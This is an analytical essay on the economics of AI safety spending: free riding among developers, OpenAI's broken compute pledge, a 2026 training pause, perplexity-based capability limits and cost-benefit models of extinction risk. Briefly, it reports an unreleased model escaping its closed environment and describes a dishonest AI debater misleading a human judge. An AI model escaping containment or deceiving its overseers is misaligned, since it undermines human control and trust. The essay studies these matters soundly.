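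Some people go further and argue that until AI systems are capable of causing a catastrophe, safety work that prevents warning signs may do harm, because a serious but contained accident could persuade governments to act. This holds only if the warning comes early enough, people learn the right lesson from it, and the accident stays contained, which is a lot to assume. A related worry is that safety teams make a company look safer than it is and so weaken the case for regulation. This is easier to accept because it requires only that outsiders find it hard to judge the teams' work.

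*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, gives a reason to expect the opposite response. If each further gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, anything that strengthens the developer, such as a comfortable lead over rivals, makes it more willing to spend on safety. Leaks weaken this effect, because rivals pick up a developer's advances through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

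Faster development by firms seems more likely to cancel part of the safety gain than all or none of it. That would be consistent with the 2026 racing model, in which it cancelled only part.

### What companies have promised and done

Developers have made many promises about safety. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "providing public goods", and it predicted that OpenAI would publish less of its research in general while sharing safety research would become more important. More recently, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* urged the leading developers to agree on safety principles and share what they learn about safety. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 explaining how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are still voluntary, and a plan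 for managing risk doesn't show how much a company spends on research.

In 2024, Oscar Delaney and two colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered how groups of AI systems behave together, or how to design systems whose structure makes them safe, and the reviewers did not expect the companies to gain much more reason to study these subjects. This is roughly what we would expect if this research is a public good. But the review covers a period before AI agents became major products, and published papers are an imperfect measure because companies keep some of their safety work private.

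A commitment of computing power is harder to fake, since safety researchers need it to run experiments and every hour they use is unavailable for products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

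OpenAI had set no yearly schedule for the pledge and given outsiders no way to check it. The company therefore lost little by breaking it, while keeping it would have left less computing power for products that bring in revenue. A single case can't show how developers in general behave, but it suggests that donors and governments should be wary of treating a pledge as money already spent.

OpenAI has been readier to commit resources when its own systems were out of control. Liu reports that after the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The similarity to the 2023 figure is a coincidence, because this is a share of a different total and supports day-to-day protection, not long-term research. The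 commitment is still substantial, but it mostly protects OpenAI from the consequences of its own training runs.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic released a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor them. If other developers did the same, outsiders could check a promise like the one OpenAI made in 2023. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on a slower pace, which suggests that a company's choices depend partly on what it expects other companies to do.

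### Restraint as a second free-rider problem

A developer can also contribute to safety by building AI more slowly. Everyone benefits if researchers have more time to understand a powerful system before a stronger one arrives, but the company that waits bears the losses from the delay.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is an example. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed environment. Part of the training resumed two weeks later, but the largest planned run remained on hold. The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Its revenue had risen 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and Liu reports that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. People outside the company could not easily tell whether the pause was really about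 safety, and a few online commenters suspected that it was marketing or cover for a training run that had gone badly.

Restraint is in one way harder to supply than safety research, because a pause loses much of its value if a competitor uses the time to take the lead, while a safety discovery stays useful whatever other companies do. Restraint is something like a weakest-link good, since the pace of the whole field depends largely on the least restrained of the leading developers.

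*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Altman later took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

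Any agreement needs a way to measure what it limits. In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next. The average of −ln p over the passage is the model's loss, and perplexity is e^loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

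On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI argued that without common rules, cautious developers would fall behind. It mentioned a pause of its own in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost".

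The proposal does not ask companies to stop competing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that announced it, credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. This is consistent with Askell and colleagues' 2019 point that companies can agree to maintain some level of safety and still compete in their research.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, its chief science officer, agreed that the world must avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, but thought that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn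 to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where progress would not count towards the limit.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress could continue under a limit on perplexity. The study used reasoning models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose 52% as fast as they did among the leading open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they do, and a limit could change the result by shifting more research to the later stages of training.

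Even with a better measure, companies would still be tempted to cheat. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for rivals to cooperate. The first three are that the rivals trust one another, that they all gain a lot from cooperating, and that they all lose a lot if nobody does. The other two are that a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating. AI developers have a great deal to gain from avoiding a catastrophe together, but without inspections or penalties, a company that respected the limit could lose customers and staff to one that secretly exceeded it.

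The exchange may have built a little trust. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Anthropic published its own figures within about two weeks, so both companies gave up some secrecy, though neither risked very much.

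Disclosing progress can increase the risk if no agreement follows. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. When enmity is high, this can make the race more dangerous than if each team knew only its own capabilities. But they also recognised that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement requires, so companies that want binding limits have to reveal how close the race is before they know whether anyone will agree to slow down.

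## How much should be spent on long-term AI risk

A government that funds safety research captures more of the benefit than a company would, but still only a small part. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, explained why that share is especially small for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Reducing such a risk is a public good for the whole world, so even a large nation captures only a fraction of the value. The benefits also extend to future generations, so even a world government would capture only the part that goes to people now alive. Future people can't vote for more caution today, and although they would pay enormous sums for a little more of it, Bostrom wrote, they have no way to make the trade.

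Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion and is worth a total of $10 billion to people alive today, spread evenly among them, and another $10 billion to each of the next nine generations. In a country with 4% of the world's population, roughly the share of the United States, present citizens would receive $0.4 billion. That is 0.4% of the programme's total value of $100 billion and less than its cost, so they would have no selfish reason to pay for it alone.

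A longer future makes the share even smaller. Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives if a billion people lived on it at any one time for another billion years. The population of the United States is about one thirty-millionth of that number.

Dividing the benefit by population is a simplification, since people in rich countries would pay more for the same reduction in risk. Governments can also pass part of the cost on to later taxpayers by borrowing, but people alive today still decide whether to borrow and what to spend the money on.

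### What people would pay for their own survival

The economist Charles Jones asked how much people should spend on AI risk if they care only about themselves. His answer starts from a figure that governments already use when they decide whether, say, a new road barrier is worth building. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, then together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

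In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the usual US value of a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Since the payment protects all of a person's remaining life, it makes sense to spread it out. Over 20 years, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

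Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with two colleagues, he estimated that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44%.

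What Americans paid to avoid Covid may be a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe, because they would have to share that benefit with the world. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and that a government which paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone else as much as itself.

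### Jones's model

In the model, a person divides income between consumption and mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk. After some years, the danger either kills everyone or passes for good. The person should keep increasing spending on mitigation until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

If people spend x years' worth of GDP on mitigation in total, the remaining risk is:

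**δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ˣ]**

Here δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the share of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending a year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, but no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

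Jones next estimates what removing the risk is worth. The remaining life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is worth $10 million. If the danger comes in ten years, that person will have 30 years left, worth $7.5 million. After a small discount for the delay, Jones puts this at about 120 times a year's consumption, so avoiding a 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of GDP. Money can remove only half of the risk, so the willingness to pay is 0.6 years of GDP.

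Jones's condition for spending anything at all is:

**effectiveness (ξ) × years (T) × willingness to pay > 1**

The baseline values give 1/2 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. In the model, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would be 3/5 and the best amount would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

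Because nobody knows the true values of the inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, each time drawing every input at random from a range of equally likely values.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no mitigation | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 50% | 0–99% |
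| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 |

He then repeated the exercise twice, once with some concern for future generations and once with selfish people but a risk of up to 10%. In the first version, people count a future population the same size as today's. They value each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, since a newborn has about twice as long to live as a 40-year-old.

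| | Selfish, risk 0–2% | Counting future people, risk 0–2% | Selfish, risk 0–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of GDP per year | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which the best amount is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero only in simulations where the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. With the baseline values, counting future people raises the best amount from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

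### Why the yearly percentages are too high

These percentages are inconsistent with the value of life that Jones started from. In the baseline, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, or 6% of GDP a year for ten years. Nobody should pay more than that, but the model's optimal spending is 15.8% a year. At that rate, each American would pay about $134,000 over the decade to lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is $40 million per life saved, four times Jones's starting value of $10 million.

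The mismatch arises because the formula uses ten years of spending to calculate how much risk the money removes, but compares the benefit with only one year's income. If both cover the same period, the number of years cancels out, and the condition becomes effectiveness × willingness to pay > 1. The baseline then gives 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their average of 8.1% is also too high. Counting one future generation triples the benefit and raises the product to about 1, the break-even point. Whether the baseline justifies any spending could therefore depend on concern for future people, which Jones treats as an optional extra.

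Large spending can still be worthwhile if it is more effective than Jones assumed. In slides from August 2025, he described spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, as "straightforward to justify". At his value of life, spending that much every year for ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction from 1% to about 0.97%. His baseline curve lowers it only to about 0.99%, so a programme would need to reduce the risk three times as much as the curve predicts. The first $100 billion could do better than the curve predicts, because the curve treats it as hardly more effective than the next $100 billion, whereas sensible funders would start with the best projects.

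The answer also depends on other assumptions, especially how much people value becoming richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a planner, acting for all humanity, who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the danger of extinction. A planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal for safety even if the danger were small, and might prefer not to build the technology at all if some danger would always remain. The planner might still choose to build it if extra wealth keeps adding to people's welfare without limit.

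Jones had found something similar in an earlier model, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. However, if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would otherwise die of something else. Self-interest may therefore not protect future generations, because people alive today might gamble on AI to get the cures in time, while later generations would still get the cures if development took longer.

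### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley also argue from the interests of people alive today, but they start with a list of policies. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Since not everyone would die, the average American has about a 1% chance of being killed in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

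They estimate that a set of measures against all three dangers would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
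3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even with these cautious choices, and about 80% of it goes to Americans alive today. With the authors' preferred figures (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

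Very little of the $400 billion is for AI, though. Most of it would pay for pandemic defences such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring for new germs. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. By their cautious method, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The required reduction is small, which supports a large research programme much more strongly than it supports spending several per cent of GDP.

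Countries that share the cost could justify spending more than one country would alone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would benefit United States citizens by $646 billion, less than it would cost the country to fund alone, but if a group of countries split the cost, each could gain more than it paid.

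### What longtermism adds

Many longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, argue that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is too demanding to guide a democratic government, because it would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would vote it out.

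They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because the best measures would already have been funded on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, and many of the remaining measures would overlap with those. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that an escape destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Suppose also that safer laboratories would halve the first probability and an early-warning system would halve the second. Whichever measure came first would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but the second would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

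Longtermism still has a role in Shulman and Thornley's account. Governments can count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, as the US Department of Justice did when it considered how much people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If longtermists persuaded Americans to contribute an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on things that mainly benefit future people. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. A refuge would probably be more useful after a pandemic than against an AI system that was hunting for the survivors, so the argument may justify less extra spending on AI risk than on other dangers.

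The second use addresses free riding more directly. Most people would rather leave campaigning for a safer world to others, but longtermists are willing to do it. If they push for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, they help solve the present generation's collective action problem and also protect later generations.

Some longtermists object that voters find cost-benefit analysis boring, though it impresses civil servants, and may respond better to a moral appeal. The two approaches are compatible, because a government can use cost-benefit analysis to decide what to fund while campaigners offer whatever honest reasons voters find persuasive.

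### How reliable the inputs are

All these calculations depend on probabilities that are personal judgments. No AI catastrophe has killed billions of people, so there is no record from which to estimate the probability of one. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari warns that question wording and overconfidence can distort such answers, and quotes critics who thought the survey approached the subject from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that slightly rewording the questions in an earlier survey changed the answers implausibly.

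Bostrom replies that not knowing whether something is safe is itself a reason for caution. If you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion in a cave, it makes sense to stay out. But this doesn't tell us how much to spend on safety research. Jones said in an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that a 1% risk is enough to justify economically large action. In his own model, though, a 0.1% risk justifies none, and surveys aren't reliable enough to distinguish between the two. Lashkari adds that people who dislike unknown odds might plan for the worst probability they consider plausible, which would usually mean spending more.

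The effectiveness of spending is even less certain. Jones had no data from which to estimate it, so he let it vary from no effect to almost complete success. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This seems plausible, but they did not measure it. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume. Their measures cover more dangers, which may explain some of the difference, but most of it reflects different guesses about how much spending reduces risk.

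Neither paper accounts for spending that makes things worse. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online summary of Jones's paper, observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Even helpful research may lose some of its effect if companies respond by speeding up AI development. Better evidence of what a given programme achieves would help more in determining the right budget than another survey about the probability of extinction.

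### Why research grants are the wrong comparison

In the same summary, the pseudonymous writer Impatient_Longtermist (2025) compares Jones's 1–8% of GDP with an estimate of just over $100 million for worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000–15,000 times as much. Even if Jones's percentages were right, the comparison would be misleading, because mitigation covers much more than research. Almost all of the 4% of GDP in the Covid example was lost economic activity. Possible forms of mitigation in Jones's slides include slowing down AI and concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine, as well as safety research. If a country delayed a profitable technology by a year, the lost income would count towards Jones's 1–8% even if the country funded no safety research.

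The $100 million also leaves out costs that developers already bear, such as monitoring their models or pausing a training run. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast companies develop AI, so it is hard to separate mitigation from slower development. For comparison, he estimates that the United States spends 0.6–1.2% of GDP on dealing with climate change, and most of that spending clearly isn't on research.

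Long-term AI safety research probably couldn't absorb 1% of US GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year. At $1 million per researcher for salary and computing power, that would employ 310,000 people in a field where experienced supervisors are scarce. A sensible research budget could be many times today's and still be a small fraction of 1% of GDP.

Donors face a stricter test than governments. Another commenter on the summary pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million value. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was applying the standards of US policymakers, who weigh the lives of their own citizens, and was not asking where charity does the most good. AI safety could still meet the stricter test, because donors can count everyone in the world. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would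 save about 8,000 lives on average, which is worth about $40 million at $5,000 each. To meet the test, AI safety spending would have to be effective enough to achieve that reduction for $40 million or less.

Chevalier compared the value of life that Jones uses with what the United States has spent to reduce another global danger, asteroid strikes. The country spent about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, to develop ways of finding and deflecting asteroids. By her rough calculation, this halved the 2.4 in a million annual chance that an asteroid would destroy the country or a large part of it. Over ten years, the spending comes to about $0.75 million per American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

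Low spending doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about extinction. In one survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Free riding between countries can explain why Europe spends little and most countries almost nothing, but it can't fully explain the American figure, since the calculation counts only American lives.

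### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The longtermist argument can justify far more spending than any of these calculations. Bostrom multiplied his 10¹⁶ possible future lives by a reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, which gives an expected 100 million lives saved. Larger estimates of future lives, which include settlement of other planets and conscious computer programs, make even smaller reductions seem worth more than any ordinary good. Bostrom concluded that people who want to help humanity as a whole should generally try to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

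Many people distrust this kind of reasoning because it lets a speculative project outweigh the certain rescue of millions. With stakes so large, someone can justify almost anything by claiming it has a tiny effect on the probability of extinction, and nobody can check the claim. It is also hard to know whether such a small effect is positive or negative. A conference on AI risk might inspire a useful discovery, or it might persuade a rich attendee to start another AI company. If the chances of help and harm are nearly equal, multiplying by 10¹⁶ mostly increases the uncertainty. Bostrom recognised part of the problem. He called his principle a rule of thumb, noted that philosophers had not resolved how to treat extremely small chances, and warned that alarm about speculative risks could lead to oppressive policies and even increase the danger.

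The objection is much weaker against the arguments about people alive today. A 1% chance of dying in the next decade is not tiny, and governments already pay to reduce much smaller risks. Studies that estimate the value of a statistical life often ask what people would pay to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. A single donor may change the probability of catastrophe by far less than that, but this is true of anyone who contributes to a large joint effort. If a thousand donors each lower the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, together they lower it by 0.1 points, so ignoring each contribution because it is small would mean ignoring the total reduction as well.

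Dismissing risks that seem extremely unlikely can also be dangerous. If an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably much higher, so most of the real risk may come from such mistakes. Claims that a project reduces extinction risk by one in a billion call for the same caution. It seems more sensible to base budgets on effects large enough to debate with evidence, and to treat the size of the future as a reason to be generous when the case is close.

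### Whether future people count

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end a history that might last another billion years.

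How much to spend depends on whether it matters that more people come to exist. Beckstead says in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that the importance of preventing extinction is "highly sensitive" to the answer. Those who think it doesn't matter can say that extinction harms the people it kills but not people who are never born, because they never miss anything. On this view, Bostrom's public good has far fewer beneficiaries than he thought.

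Public opinion about extinction is divided and easy to shift. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Either many people already care about the future but rarely think about it, or the questions were leading.

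Bostrom also gives reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on adding up future lives. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought that people owe some loyalty to the shared project of human history, including its science, its art and parents' hopes for their grandchildren. Such reasons could persuade someone who sees no value in creating more people, but they don't show how much to spend.

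Ordinary cost-benefit analysis largely avoids the disagreement by discounting future benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in 100 years counts for about 5% of its value, and at 7% for about 0.1%, even if the people who would receive it are certain to exist.

Some existential catastrophes would not cause extinction, however. If AI helped a dictatorship control the world permanently, billions of people would still be born and live under it. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born can still want to spare those people from living under a dictatorship. They would benefit from research that prevented it, but like people who might never exist, they have no say in today's budgets.

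## Whether to do the research early or wait

Someone who thinks AI poses a large risk could still reasonably put off paying for research. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) compares work done early with the same work done later. A researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may then learn that another danger mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord called this problem nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, when people would know more and have better tools.

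Other work is worth more if it comes early. Ord gave three examples:

- **Setting direction.** If a field is heading the wrong way, it wastes less effort the sooner someone notices.
- **Building skills.** A degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end, and the same goes for making an organisation run well.
- **Growing the field.** An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

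Ord therefore recommended concentrating on these for about a decade, then doing more of the specific research. He made exceptions for early research that attracted academics, kept donors interested or showed whether a risk was real.

Ord later added a point from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt that favours starting research sooner. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives in two years, when the world will have spent $2 billion on safety research, and a 90% chance that it arrives in fifteen years, when the total will be $50 billion. If every doubling of total spending does equal good, an extra dollar does 25 times as much good in the early case. A dollar spent now helps in both cases, while a dollar saved for ten years helps only in the late one. The saved dollar would have to grow almost fourfold to do as much expected good.

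Nobody knows which case is true. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their work as a joint portfolio with this uncertainty in mind.

### Research that has to happen in order

Ord thought that deep research might need a long series of stages, each depending on the one before, just as builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper until the first is standing. If a safety method takes five stages of two years each, a funder who starts eight years before the deadline will be too late, however many people they hire. Ord was less sure of this than of his other points, and the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. Starting early also increases the chance of working on the wrong problem.

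The history of a method called debate suggests that such sequences occur in AI safety. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side will win. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose the method in 2018, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, how Beth Barnes tested it at OpenAI with people in place of the AI systems. They debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found a flaw in the rules, fixed it, ran the debates again and found another. Eventually she reached a flaw that nobody could fix. A dishonest debater could give an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, and the judge had no good reason to reject it. Irving says there is still no good solution. Hiring ten times as many people at the start would probably not have saved much time, because each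 round depended on the results of the last.

Some stages also have to wait for better AI. According to Irving, when today's models debate each other, their reasoning breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours. Researchers can work out on paper how a long debate between superhuman systems should go, but they can't run one yet.

Institutions also take time to build. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably be slow to develop. Such a community would be most useful if powerful AI is a long way off, but people would still lose something by waiting to build it.

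### Training researchers or investing the money

Suppose a donor can spend a dollar on training researchers now, or invest it for five years and then spend it on research. The answer depends on three assumptions, with illustrative values here:

- **Deadline:** powerful AI arrives in ten years, and research after that comes too late.
- **Growth:** training takes two years. In the third year, the trainees' research is worth 25 cents more than it costs to employ them. This surplus grows by 10% a year as they gain experience and teach others.
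- **Return:** invested money grows by 7% a year after inflation. When the donor spends it at the start of the sixth year, each dollar buys a dollar's worth of research.

The table shows how much research the original dollar produces, and what happens when one assumption changes.

| | Train now | Invest for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions as above | $2.86 | $1.40 |
| The trainees' surplus doesn't grow | $2.00 | $1.40 |
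| Investments return 30% a year | $2.86 | $3.71 |
| AI arrives in six years | $1.16 | $1.40 |
| AI arrives in four years | $0.53 | $0 |

Without the growth, training is less attractive but still the better choice. Investing becomes better once the return rises above about 23% a year. A shorter deadline can favour either choice. If AI arrives in six years, investing is better because the trainees have only four productive years. If AI arrives in four, training is better because the investor won't have spent the money before it stops being useful. Nearsightedness also matters. If half the training turned out to be in the wrong subjects, the two choices would be about equal under the original assumptions.

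*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much fuller model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In the model, one funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers and savings. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first spending achieves little, later spending achieves a lot, and then the gains level off.

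They tentatively concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%. Both ends of the range came from cases where safety is hard to achieve. If AGI was likely by about 2030, the funder had to rush to reach the steep part of the curve and spent around 35% a year. If AGI was likely by about 2050, the funder could save first and spent only about 5% a year. The inputs were their own guesses, including an assumption that the movement's capital was growing by 20% a year and that this growth would slow.

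In a simpler model from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best spending plan also depends on when AGI is expected. If AGI is very unlikely within the decade, the best plan is to invest everything and fund no research yet. Spending should rise to about 3% a year once the expected date is a few decades away. A funder who thinks AGI may be only a few years off can't use either model to justify a long wait at ordinary rates of return.

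### Patient and impatient funders

Those two models leave out other funders, who may disagree about when to spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) studies funders who support the same public good but differ in patience. Each has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it. They all benefit from the total spending at each date, with diminishing returns, but an impatient funder gives less weight to later benefits.

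Suppose there are two periods, now and later, and savings earn no interest. An impatient funder has $60 million and a patient funder has $40 million. The impatient funder wants $80 million of the combined $100 million spent now, so it spends all its money immediately. The patient funder wants the combined money split equally between the two periods. Since the $60 million already spent is more than the $50 million it wants spent now, it saves everything. If it had split its own money equally instead, total spending would have been $80 million now and $20 million later, as the impatient funder wanted.

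In the simplest cases Trammell considers, only the less patient funders pay for the early years, and only the more patient ones pay for the later years. This gives the less patient funders what he calls a "first-mover advantage", because they can spend freely now and leave later funding to the others.

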